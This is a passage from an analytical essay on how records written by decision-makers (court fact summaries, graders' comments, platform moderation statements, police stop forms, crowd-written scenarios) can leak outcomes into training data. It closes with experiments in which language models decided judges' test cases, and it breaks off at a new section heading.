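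Some details suggest that new information explains only part of the improvement. LEGAL-BERT can read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a description, and H-BERT reads short extracts from the first eight numbered facts. Medvedeva and colleagues note that these opening passages are generally about the applicant and the procedure, while the disputed events usually come later. Yet LEGAL-BERT scored 0.90 on the later descriptions in 2019. If the improvement came mainly from the state's version of the disputed events, it would be surprising for a model that reads only the opening passages to improve so much.

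The SVM also relied on longer phrases in the later descriptions. Its 100 most important features averaged 2.5 words there, compared with 1.4 in the earlier descriptions, where most were single words or common pairs such as "public prosecutor". Longer phrases are more likely to be stock wording, which a court may use more often with one outcome than with the other. But a longer phrase can also describe a real circumstance more precisely, so the difference in length is only a hint that the SVM relied on stock wording.

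Stock wording could also come from the type of document. The "no violation" group included applications that the court had rejected as inadmissible on their merits, which it does in an admissibility decision rather than a full ruling. If the two types open with different stock phrases, a model could learn to recognise the type and infer the result from it. The earlier summaries would not contain this clue, because the court wrote them before it knew which type of document the case would end in. This would still be outcome leakage, but it would come from the document's format rather than from a judge shading the facts. Aletras and colleagues also included inadmissible cases, and neither study tested for this leakage.

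So the gap probably combines real information, wording chosen to fit the verdict and traces of the court's paperwork, in unknown proportions. It isn't a strict upper limit on leakage, because the earlier descriptions included the court's questions to the government, which were sometimes leading and may also have helped the forecasts.

If the court's facts give away the verdict, the students tested in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) seem not to have noticed. The 41 final-year students were paid to read the facts from fair-trial rulings and say whether the court had found a violation. They were right 51% of the time, while always answering "violation" would have been right 60% of the time. Law students who had studied human rights law did no better than computer science students. Yet Aletras and colleagues had reported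 82% accuracy on the same kind of text and the same article of the Convention, though on only 80 cases.

Mumford and colleagues concluded that descriptions of the facts may not be enough to work out a verdict, and remarked that although the facts might contain clues to the outcome, "this has not been proven". The students' failure is evidence against one form of leakage, in which the court slants the facts so heavily that any reader can guess the verdict. It is much weaker evidence against clues that are visible only across many cases. The students improved slightly after seeing eight practice cases with the answers, while even the smallest training set used by Medvedeva and colleagues had 640 cases. Someone who has read eight rulings can't know that a routine phrase about procedure usually appears when the applicant loses. If the models rely on clues like this, an editor who reads each description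 and deletes anything suspicious would miss most of them.

### Forecasts from other early records

Medvedeva and colleagues are unusual in testing both kinds of description on the same cases. Most of the other evidence comes from comparing separate studies, and Medvedeva and McBride's survey collects much of it. Some of the papers that used text from the rulings themselves report near-perfect results, such as 99% accuracy for French courts and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights. Of the 12 papers with suitable data, only seven used text as input, and only one of those exceeded 70% accuracy. That paper reached 75% using the European Court's early summaries, but the better models in the later study, shown in the table above, reached between 65% and 68% on the same kind of summaries.

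Other documents from early in a case gave similar results. One study of American class actions reached 67% using the plaintiffs' claims, and another reached 61% for civil motions using the complaints that opened the cases. Two papers that forecast US Supreme Court decisions from variables coded by experts were right about 70% of the time. In a third paper, adding the oral argument raised the figure to 74%. The highest figure on the list, 79%, comes from a study that added the weather and news trends to its data, neither of which a court's ruling would normally mention.

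The pattern is consistent, but the comparison is rough because the studies cover different courts, some of which may be less predictable. Early documents also usually present one side's account, and they are harder to collect, so studies that use them often have fewer cases.

Collecting briefs can take a lot of work. For *Does Lawyering Matter?* (2022), Tippett, Alexander and colleagues wanted the briefs that both sides had filed on motions for summary judgment in American employment cases. Law students collected them individually, because the main commercial databases allow users to download only one brief at a time and the federal courts charge ten cents a page. The main analysis covered 444 cases. The researchers chose these briefs because they are rich in facts and legal argument, and because both sides have good reason to make their best case at that stage.

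They found that citations best predicted whether a brief would win. Briefs that cited the same cases as other briefs tended to win, and those with unusual citations tended to lose, while average sentence length made no difference. The citations themselves may not persuade judges, since a long list of well-chosen cases may instead reflect a strong claim or a client who could pay for the research.

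The study by Tippett and colleagues also shows how easily a forecasting score can mislead. Employers filed 98% of the motions, and judges granted 76%, so the study used the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Knowing only whether a brief came from the side that filed the motion gives a score of 0.481. Medvedeva and McBride list the study's result as 0.48, so that figure doesn't show how much the text of the briefs added.

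A study of complaints against American lawyers comes closer to showing how prediction changes once the deciding body has described the case. Karl Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether a bar association would investigate a complaint or close it. As Medvedeva and colleagues report, the text of the complaints gave a score of 0.52, and adding background details such as the lawyer's history raised it only to 0.55. Adding the codes that the association's intake staff assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70. The staff may have recognised serious misconduct that an angry client had described badly. They may also have chosen codes with a likely result in mind.

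### Evidence and judge-found facts

Liu and colleagues tried to measure how much a judge's findings of fact help a model. Their dataset, LFPBench, covers 657 Chinese civil cases. For each of the plaintiff's claims, a model had to say whether the court fully supported, partly supported or rejected it. In one version of the task, the model received the list of evidence the parties had submitted. In another, it received the facts as the judge had found them.

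The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four general-purpose language models. Two models specialised in law did little better than guessing, so they are of no use for this comparison.

| | Evidence, defendant submitted some | Judge's facts, defendant submitted some | Evidence, defendant submitted none | Judge's facts, defendant submitted none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 61.5 |
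| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.4 | 51.2 | 57.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.2 | 44.7 | 49.5 | 56.7 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 34.7 | 35.5 | 48.9 | 47.4 |
| Average | 43.6 | 45.9 | 51.6 | 57.5 |

Across all the cases, the models averaged 46.7% with the evidence and 50.5% with the judge's facts, a difference of less than four percentage points. (Liu and colleagues report this as a 7.42% decrease, relative to the higher figure.) The effect is much smaller than in the Strasbourg cases. One likely reason is that the researchers prompted these models rather than training them on pairs of facts and verdicts. The models could therefore use the content of the facts, but they had no chance to learn how Chinese judges word their findings after each type of outcome. If much of the Strasbourg gap came from such wording habits, we should expect a smaller gap here. But the courts, questions and scoring also differ,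 so this is only a plausible explanation.

The judge's facts raised the average by about two points when the defendant had submitted evidence and by about six when the defendant hadn't. For GPT-4o, the figures were one and eleven. This is surprising because a judge's findings ought to be most useful when the two sides contradict each other, since they save the model from having to work out whom to believe.

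When only one side offers evidence, little in the list suggests that a claim might fail. The judge's account may then be the first sign that the plaintiff hasn't proved something. In contested cases, the models may struggle even after someone has settled the facts, because they still have to apply the law and decide how much of the claim to allow. Liu and colleagues don't test either explanation.

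The order of the evidence also affected the models' accuracy. In cases where both sides had submitted evidence, Liu and colleagues asked the models to predict the facts first and then the judgment, and changed only the order of the evidence. GPT-4o was right 42% of the time when the defendant's evidence came first and 49% when the plaintiff's did. Giving it the judge's facts in the same kind of case changed its accuracy by less. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well use both the evidence and the judge's facts better.

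The comparison could understate or overstate the gap, because the lists of evidence came from the rulings. The lists may contain some leakage too, in which case the true gap is larger. But they also leave out much of the original contracts, messages and photographs. A model with the full documents might have done better, which would make the true gap smaller.

### Recent systems

Researchers still use text from rulings. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) presents a large Indian dataset on the grounds that facts alone give a more realistic test than whole rulings. The facts still come from the published rulings, where law students marked the factual passages, so models that use them are classifying decisions rather than forecasting them.

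Even so, the best model trained on the students' selections scored only about 0.61 when tested on them. Facts from a ruling don't guarantee a high score, perhaps because Indian judges describe the facts more even-handedly, or because the marked passages exclude most of the phrases that hint at the outcome. Another part of the dataset in *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* offers some support for the second explanation. Software picked out the facts in that part, and the best score was 0.79. The software's labels are unreliable, so some of the court's reasoning may have been included. However, that part also has different cases, a different amount of training data and less evenly balanced outcomes, which may also explain the higher score.

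*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to find each decision recorded in an Indian appeal document, keeps those made by the court hearing the appeal, and summarises that court's ruling. It then compares the summary with what the appellant wanted. With GPT-4o mini, the system scored 81.5 out of 100 on one set of appeals. Without the step that extracts individual decisions, accuracy on another, much smaller set fell from 80% to 72%. Such a system could help sort or explain old appeals. Nair and Anish also suggest that such systems could help courts prioritise appeals, but a pending appeal has no decisions by the appeal court to extract.

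The largest test so far of predicting outcomes in cases that are still open is *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gathered 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 American states. At every filing, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record at that point. They excluded the document that recorded the final outcome and everything filed on or after its date. Information about similar cases, judges and law firms came only from cases that had finished before the new one began. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

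A language model wrote a short summary of each document and answered standard questions about it, and a separate statistical model made forecasts from these and other features. The forecasts were right for 61% of the filings in the test cases, while always predicting a settlement would have been right for 45%. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the most useful information. When the statistical model put the chance of a win or a loss above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but this happened for only about one filing in twenty.

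The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between this 61% and the 79% or 92% from Strasbourg to leakage. Lera and colleagues predicted one of three outcomes, while the older studies predicted one of two, and a settlement depends on what the parties agree as well as on what a judge thinks. Their cases come from ordinary trial courts and include many that never reached a ruling. Some of the recorded outcomes are also wrong, because a settlement that appears in the files only as a dismissal counts as a loss for the plaintiff.

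A case with ten filings produces ten forecasts, so long cases have more influence on the 61%. Lera and colleagues found that long cases are harder to predict from the start, so the share of cases forecast correctly could be higher than the share of filings. To measure leakage, someone would have to run the same model on the judges' final accounts of the same cases, as Medvedeva and colleagues did.

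One American finding bears on the Strasbourg gap. Lera and colleagues expected that forecasts might become more certain as a case proceeds, because the defendant answers the complaint, both sides file evidence and the judge rules on motions. Among cases of the same final length, the forecasts did not become more certain. If adding the other side's account were enough to raise a model's accuracy from 65% to 92%, the American forecasts should have become noticeably more confident once the defendant had replied. The courts are very different, and the model reduces each document to a few numbers that may miss what the reply adds. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that the state's account explains most of the improvement in Strasbourg.

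## Grades, moderation logs, police forms and invented scenarios

Medvedeva and colleagues could compare two descriptions of the same Strasbourg cases because both had survived. Whether other records written by the decider can be checked depends on what other evidence remains. A grade can be checked against the student's essay, which marking leaves unchanged. When a platform removes a post, outsiders can usually see only the stated reason. The officer's own form used to be almost the only record of a police stop, but body-worn cameras now capture many stops. Some datasets consist of scenarios that paid workers invented to fit a given verdict, so there was never an event to compare them with.

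### Graded essays

A grader judges little besides the essay, so the essay is a better record of the situation than a party's brief or a court's early summary. A model that predicts the mark from the essay alone is forecasting, because the essay was finished before grading began. The grader's judgment can leak into the model's input only through what the grader adds, mainly comments and sub-scores (separate marks for qualities such as argument, structure and style).

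Universities often expect graders to use written criteria to arrive at a mark. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers at two British universities to think aloud while they graded two written assignments. The lecturers judged each piece of work as a whole rather than criterion by criterion. Many didn't use the written criteria at all, and those who did mostly used them afterwards to refine, check or justify a mark they already had in mind.

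A comment such as "limited use of sources" may therefore be true of the essay without having influenced the mark, just as judges swayed by sympathy found sound legal arguments for their decisions. But the criteria can still matter, because a lecturer who checks a mark against them may change it. The 12 graders also knew that researchers were listening, so they may not have graded as they normally would. *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2016) reached a compatible conclusion, that grading at this level is so "complex, intuitive and tacit" that graders will inevitably differ.

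Sub-scores have a similar problem, the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression spills over into ratings of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character rose and fell together more closely than seemed believable. In *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition*, Engelhard (1994) looked for it among 15 people who had scored 264 school compositions in the US state of Georgia. Two showed signs of it and seemed to be scoring each composition as a whole, so the effect may be concentrated in a few graders. Similar sub-scores don't prove a halo effect, since students who argue well may also spell well.

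Suppose two essays both deserve 4 out of 10 for spelling, but the grader's overall impression is 8 for the first and 4 for the second. If the grader records spelling scores halfway between the deserved score and the overall impression, the essays get 6 and 4. A model trained on many scores like these will learn to give higher spelling scores to essays with good arguments. Its scores will closely match the graders' but mislead students about their spelling. Because the essays survive, anyone can discover this by counting the misspellings.

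Whether training on graders' comments helps depends on how the developer uses them. If the model reads the comment along with the essay, it can infer the mark from a phrase like "an excellent piece of work", and it will do much worse on new essays that have no comments. This problem doesn't arise if the model reads only the essay and has to produce both the mark and the comment. The comments may then help, because they identify particular strengths and weaknesses, which a mark alone can't do. But if graders write comments mainly to defend their marks, the model will learn to write convincing defences that don't necessarily explain the marks it gives.

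Language models can now grade without any training on a particular grader's marks. Eric Posner, the law professor who co-wrote *Judge AI*, gave ChatGPT contracts exams he had already graded, with little guidance, and found a very high correlation between its grades and his own. He and four other professors then tested this more systematically on exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that the correlations were consistently high, and that some approached the agreement between a professor's first and second grading of the same exams.

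This suggests that the exam answers contain most of what determines the grade. But a high correlation means only that the professor and the model ranked the exams similarly. The model could have marked every exam five points lower, or valued different qualities that tend to occur with the ones the professor valued, and still have ranked them the same way.

The model came closest to the professors when it had a detailed rubric. This is hard to reconcile with graders ignoring their criteria, though a law exam rubric may be much more specific than the general criteria British lecturers use for essays. A detailed rubric also gives both the professor and the model less room to reward a creative answer. Posner thinks an exam probably has a range of reasonable grades rather than one correct grade. He suggests using the model to flag exams on which it and the professor differ sharply so that someone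 can reread them, which is possible only because the students' answers are still available.

### Removed posts

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts content must tell users why it has restricted their posts or accounts. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises what this *statement of reasons* has to contain:

- the restriction, and where relevant the territory it covers and how long it lasts
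- the facts and circumstances the company relied on
- whether it used automated means
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision

Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to an enormous public database run by the European Commission. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the database leaves out the moderated content for privacy reasons. An outside researcher who wants to learn how people moderate can therefore see each decision and the reasons given for it, but not the post.

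The explanations are often too general to make up for this. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, soon after the database opened. The only free-text field that every platform must always fill in is the one for facts and circumstances, which has room for 5,000 characters. Google Shopping, which filed over half of the statements, put the same text there in 99.5% of its own, listing the kinds of information it generally considers, such as product data and website quality. TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5% of its statements, saying that it had acted on its "own-initiative investigations". Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences between them, one for content and one for accounts, both saying only that the item violated the terms of use.

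The ban on personal data gives companies some reason to be vague. But AliExpress gave specific explanations, for example that a seller had selected the wrong brand name for a product. Other fields can be more informative than the facts field. Google Shopping's most common ground was a promotional overlay on an image (37%), and TikTok's was harassment and bullying (33%), but Facebook always gave the same section of its terms of service as the ground.

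These standard texts are the same for every removal, so they can't help a model learn why a platform treated one post differently from another. A court's account of the facts has almost the opposite problem, because it may give away the verdict.

Platforms also choose a category from a menu of 17, of which 14 name a kind of harm or illegality and three are catch-alls. Ranucci and colleagues found that the categories overlap. The catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" includes nudity, age restrictions and goods that the platform doesn't allow, all of which resemble material covered by more specific categories. Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so both labels can be true, and the menu has no rule for choosing between them. Two moderators could therefore agree completely about a post and still log different reasons, which would count as a disagreement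 about the post when a model is trained on those labels.

Ranucci and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to match passages from the published rules of 31 services to the categories. The catch-all received 21% of the matches, often alongside a specific category. This is weak evidence of overlap, because when a human reader checked 75 passages, only about 30% of the model's matches to specific categories agreed with the reader's. The menu's wording is better evidence because anyone can read it.

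Kaushal and colleagues found that 99.8% of statements relied on the platform's own terms rather than on the law. The figure comes from a field that records only which of the two the platform relied on. Ranucci and colleagues mistake it for the share of statements that used the catch-all category. The category is recorded separately, so a statement can cite the terms and still name a specific category of harm.

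Later studies have found similar problems. According to the review by Ranucci and colleagues, Groesch and colleagues reported that nearly half the platforms they examined added nothing meaningful to the compulsory category. Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms rarely fill in the optional fields, and that their practices still differed after the Commission issued more detailed reporting rules.

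Even perfect explanations would leave two gaps. Platforms file a statement when they restrict something, but not when they review a post and leave it up. A model trained only on the database could therefore at most learn to distinguish kinds of restriction, not how moderators decide whether to restrict a post. Software also makes many of the decisions. In the November 2023 data, Google Shopping, TikTok, Google Maps and AliExpress reported that most or all of their decisions were fully automated, and these four filed about 72% of the statements. The database is therefore mostly a record of automated decisions, although people wrote the rules that the software applies.

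Wikipedia's deletion discussions offer a useful contrast because they take place in public before anyone makes the final decision, and they include arguments from the side that loses. The article usually stays up during the discussion. Editors are supposed to refer to the site's policies, but Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023), in *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, found that only 20% of comments in English explicitly mentioned a policy, and as few as 2% in German and Turkish. They built a dataset that links each editor's position to a stated reason and a policy, and showed that a model could predict the position and the policy together with high accuracy. A comment may still reveal its writer's vote, because an editor who argues for deletion has already taken a side.

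### Police stops

American police may briefly detain someone if they have *reasonable suspicion* of a crime, a standard from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). The officer must be able to point to specific facts, not just a hunch. In New York City, officers recorded those facts on a form called the UF-250. At first they described their grounds in their own words, but after a legal settlement in 2003 they ticked boxes instead. The city and the people who had sued it chose the main boxes together, from grounds that courts had accepted. The form therefore made it easy for officers to give a legally acceptable reason, whatever had caught their attention.

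In *Following the Script*, Fagan and Geller (2015) analysed about 4.6 million of these forms from 2004 to 2012. They argue that officers developed "scripts", standard accounts of suspicion that they could apply to almost any encounter. Commanders were demanding more stops while serious crime was falling, so officers needed grounds that were easy to claim. Officers also often completed the paperwork after the encounter, when they knew whether their suspicion had been right.

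Several patterns support this argument. Officers ticked boxes for furtive or evasive behaviour in about 40% of stops in 2004 and over 60% in 2011. The average number of grounds per stop rose from 3.0 to 3.8, and the share of stops with five or more grew from 16.5% to 29.5%. Most tellingly, when Fagan and Geller divided the city's precincts into five groups by crime rate, officers in the safest group were about as likely as those in the most dangerous to tick the box for an area with a high incidence of crime.

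The rates might be almost equal across the city because officers in safe precincts stop people mainly on a few dangerous streets. Fagan's analysis of much smaller areas gave similar results, which makes that less likely. Another possible explanation is that the box refers to the type of offence under investigation, and a precinct with little violence could still have many burglaries. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if such differences made the rates almost equal everywhere.

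Fagan and Geller also tested whether the stated grounds helped explain the pattern of stops. They first estimated the number of stops in each precinct and quarter from features such as local crime, population and the number of officers on patrol. They then added the percentage of stops in which officers had cited each ground. For five of seven categories of stop, the model then explained at most ten percentage points more of the variation. For drug stops, the share explained rose from 29% to 52%, but the ground that helped most was "drug transaction", which nearly repeats the suspected crime.

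This doesn't prove that any particular form is false. An officer may really have seen someone turn away suddenly, and the stated ground for a stop can be accurate in every case without explaining why one precinct has more stops than another. But a researcher who took the forms literally would conclude that furtive behavior in New York had increased greatly in seven years.

In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) used the same forms to predict whether officers would find a weapon when they stopped someone they suspected of illegally carrying one. They trained a model on 301,513 such stops from 2009 and 2010, using the officer's stated grounds, the location, the time and details of the person. On 288,158 stops from the next two years, the model ranked a stop where officers found a weapon above one where they didn't about 83% of the time. Officers found weapons, usually knives,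 in only 3% of these stops. For 43% of the stops, the model estimated the chance of finding one at below 1%.

The model was meant to estimate the chance of finding a weapon from what the officer knew just before the stop, but the officer filled in the form afterwards. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and mention Fagan and Geller's evidence of scripts, but they assume the data are generally suitable because supervisors reviewed the forms and courts had relied on them. The assumption matters because an officer who has just found a knife has an obvious reason to tick "suspicious object", even if the knife was hidden until the search.

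A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Of 10,000 people stopped, 300 have a weapon. Before searching, officers notice a suspicious object on 60 of those 300 and on 200 of the other 9,700. In the first version, officers tick the box only in those 260 cases. In the second, they also tick it half the time when they find a weapon they hadn't noticed before the search.

| | Weapon found | No weapon | Chance of a weapon |
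|---|---|---|---|
| Box ticked, accurate forms | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| Box not ticked, accurate forms | 240 | 9,500 | 2.5% |
| Box ticked, some ticks added later | 180 | 200 | 47% |
| Box not ticked, some ticks added later | 120 | 9,500 | 1.2% |

The added ticks double the apparent value of noticing an object and make the remaining stops look about half as justified as they were. If this happened in New York, Goel and colleagues would have overestimated how many stops had almost no chance of success.

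In a simpler version of their model, "suspicious object" was by far the most important ground, with a weight of 2.6, meaning that a ticked box multiplied the estimated odds of a weapon by about 13. "Furtive movements" dropped out of the model, as we would expect if officers ticked it for all sorts of people. The weight on "suspicious object" is harder to interpret. A knife clipped to a pocket is good evidence of a knife, but the forms can't show how often the officer saw it beforehand.

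Goel and colleagues proposed that officers use the simpler model as a checklist, with three points for a suspicious object and one each for a suspicious bulge and for sights and sounds of crime. They estimated that officers could recover half the weapons with 8% of the stops. But officers would use the checklist before they knew whether the person had a weapon, so if hindsight influenced the old forms, the checklist would work less well on the street than it did on those forms.

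The overall success rate and the differences by race are safer results because they don't depend on the boxes. Officers found a weapon on 2.5% of the Black people they stopped on suspicion of carrying one, 3.6% of Hispanic people and 11% of white people. The full model also relied heavily on location and the previous year's success rate nearby, neither of which an officer can change after a search.

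Camera footage now provides a partial check. In 2013 a federal court ruled that New York's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional and appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. The monitor commissioned a study from CUNY ISLG, a research institute at the City University of New York. For that study, *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), retired judges reviewed encounters from two months in 2022 by watching the footage and reading any police reports. Of 1,178 stops that officers had reported, the judges found that 117, or 10%, lacked reasonable suspicion. The officers' supervisors had found fault with 11. The gap has persisted. The NYPD Monitor's *2025 End of Year Report* (2026) put the share of unlawful stops in the first half of 2025 at 11%, while supervisors had identified 1%.

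This gap doesn't measure how often officers misdescribed a stop. An officer can describe events accurately and be wrong about whether they justified a stop, and supervisors may be reluctant to criticise their own officers. The judges' view also wasn't entirely independent of the paperwork. When researchers found 26 stop reports after the judges had finished, they excluded those stops from the analysis of lawfulness, because reading the reports might have changed the judges' minds. Even with footage, the first two judges disagreed about the kind of encounter or whether it was lawful in about a quarter of the contacts in the main sample, and those contacts needed a third judge.

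The footage also showed how often officers filed no form at all. In encounters that officers had labelled as stops or linked to a stop report, they filed no report for 23% of the people they stopped. The judges also found unreported stops in 3% of encounters that officers had classed as less serious. There were about 200,000 of these encounters, compared with 3,398 in the group labelled as stops, so at that rate they could contain more stops than that group. As of October 2026, the monitor's website describes underreporting as a "persistent and significant problem", although it is improving.

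In the main sample, the judges found 71% of unreported stops and 72% of reported ones constitutional, although officers might be expected to hide their worst stops. So the missing forms may not have distorted the overall rate of constitutional stops much, but they would still make a count of police stops too low.

Cameras also record things that the forms omit. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, used speech recognition and language-analysis software on New York footage, because what officers say is "largely invisible in stop reports". The word "search" came up in about 46% of encounters involving a supposedly consensual search, and "consent" in about 13%. Someone might agree to a search without hearing either word, but a form that says only that the person consented doesn't show whether the officer made a clear request or gave an order.

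An officer's report is independent of the video only if the officer writes it before watching. Upturn, an advocacy group, warns in *The Illusion of Accuracy* that watching the video can change an officer's memory without the officer realising. An officer who watches first may write a report that matches the footage and adds little to it. Upturn recommends a two-step process called "clean reporting".

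### Scenarios written to fit a verdict

Crowd workers often write examples for machine-learning datasets by inventing a description to fit a label they are given. The description can't misreport an event, because none took place, and the label is usually right because the worker wrote the description to match it. But the wording can still reveal the label, as it did in the caption dataset that Gururangan and colleagues studied.

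The workers' sentences show how this happens. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For a sentence that had to be true, the worker made the caption less specific, writing that there were at least three people on a loading dock. For one that might be true, the worker added a motive, that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For one that had to be false, the worker wrote that she was "not taking money" for them. These are sensible, quick ways to finish the task, but a model can learn to recognise shortcuts that many workers use.

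Models can also learn the habits of individual writers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets in which a few workers had written most of the examples. Models did better when the input identified the worker who wrote each example, and often did worse on examples by workers whose writing was not in the training data. All the workers had the same instructions, so this is a particularly clear case of the change-of-writer problem.

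Researchers have tried both to collect better examples and to train models differently. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists ways to improve collection, such as encouraging workers to vary their wording, filtering out examples that are too easy for a model, and collecting examples over several rounds. These methods take more time and money, so the paper focuses on changes to training.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one such change. A helper model first learns to predict the label from the worker's sentence alone. During training, the method multiplies the helper's probabilities by the main model's and rescales the result to get a combined prediction. Suppose a sentence contains "nobody" and the helper gives an 84% chance that it is false. If the main model gives the three labels equal probability, the combined prediction is still 84%.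 This leaves little error to correct, so the main model learns little from that example. It learns more from examples where the helper's prediction is uncertain and the caption is needed.

Leaving out this step reduced accuracy on the caption dataset by only 0.2 percentage points, which is weak evidence that the method works. Ordinary test accuracy is also a poor measure here, because the test sentences contain the same shortcuts and a model that stopped using them might score lower.

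Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem, since GPT-4's sentences had it too. Proebsting and Poliak also tested two other language models, and found that classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on sentences from the other models than on sentences by people. This suggests that language models share some patterns in how they write, so a developer who mixed examples from several models might get less variety than expected.

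Models can take the same shortcuts with moral scenarios. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) presents ETHICS, a widely used collection. For its short scenarios about everyday morality, workers wrote one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. A worker who has to invent a clear wrong may choose theft or cruelty, and a model could then do well by recognising words associated with those acts.

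Hendrycks and colleagues had workers write pairs of similar scenarios with different verdicts, so that much of the wording appeared under both verdicts. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers made a second test set by filtering out examples that were easy for models. These steps should weaken the most obvious clues, though they can't make an invented wrong as ambiguous as many real ones.

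The longer scenarios in the same collection came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Posters may well flatter themselves, but they write before anyone votes, so the verdict can't shape the description. The researchers kept only posts on which voters overwhelmingly agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the disputes on which people's judgments differ.

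## What this means for learning human values

Developers who want a machine to learn human values usually start with a large language model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of text, including court rulings and books about law. Rulings leave out some of what influences judges, so such a model might follow the reasoning judges write down rather than the way they actually decide. In a relevant experiment, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, the war crimes appeal in which the defendant's character had swayed federal judges.

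### The judges' cases, given to language models

GPT-4o read the agreed facts, the statute and both sides' briefs in full. The trial court's ruling and the precedent were too long for it, so Posner and Saran had it summarise them first. They ran each of the four versions of the case 25 times. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favoured doing so, and in about three-quarters of runs with the other precedent. Changing the general from remorseful to defiant moved the rate by six percentage points in the opposite direction to the change among judges, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

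Law students had behaved in much the same way. When 91 of them decided the same appeal, the precedent made a difference of about 32 points and the general's character made almost none. The comparison is loose, though, because running one model 100 times is more like asking one person the same question repeatedly than polling 100 judges.

Like the judges, GPT-4o left sympathy out of its written reasons, but unlike the judges, it didn't let sympathy affect its decisions. The model cited precedent in 99% of runs, compared with 61% for the judges, and precedent did affect what it decided. GPT-4o's decisions therefore fitted the judges' style of reasoning better than the judges' own decisions did. In the first version of the paper, Posner and Saran concluded that "Judge AI is a formalist judge, not a human judge". A *formalist* decides only by applying legal rules.

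Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should too, it mentioned the remorseful general's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it gave 17 or 18 votes for upholding the conviction in every version. The defendant's character made a difference in only one attempt, when GPT-4o assessed the trial court's ruling in the role of a legal scholar. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the judges, but as they describe it, the effect was in the wrong direction, because GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic general.

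They then repeated the experiment with other models and settings. Twelve of the 14 repeats came closer to the students than to the judges, though not always close to the students. Gemini 3 Pro's rates, for example, differed from the students' by 33 points on average and from the judges' by about 60. Llama 4 Scout did favour the sympathetic general, and so did GPT-4.1 at one of two settings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reverse at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the general's character because its summaries left out the subtle details. That seems unlikely, since those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

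American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals. Posner and Saran's next study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker was badly hurt while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Those sitting in Wyoming had to use the law of the state where the accident happened. Those in South Dakota had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived.

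The eight versions varied the court, the place of the accident and which of the two friends was more sympathetic. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic friend.

The judges applied the Kansas cap less often than the law called for, in 31% of cases rather than 46%. With so few judges this may be chance, but some may have been reluctant to take two-thirds of the award away from a severely injured woman. In South Dakota, 17 judges chose Nebraska law when Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law required Kansas law, and none of them mentioned the cap. GPT-4o made the same choice in 21 runs, and in seven of these it gave Nebraska's lack of a cap as part of its reasoning.

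The judges' 52% score may also understate their accuracy. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's test lets a judge consider more than where the friends lived, so some of the "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. Under Wyoming's clearer rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the correct answer.

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, GPT-4o was right 90% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 were right only half the time. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both friends lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. A model can therefore ignore sympathy completely and still apply the law poorly.

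### Why the models kept to the law

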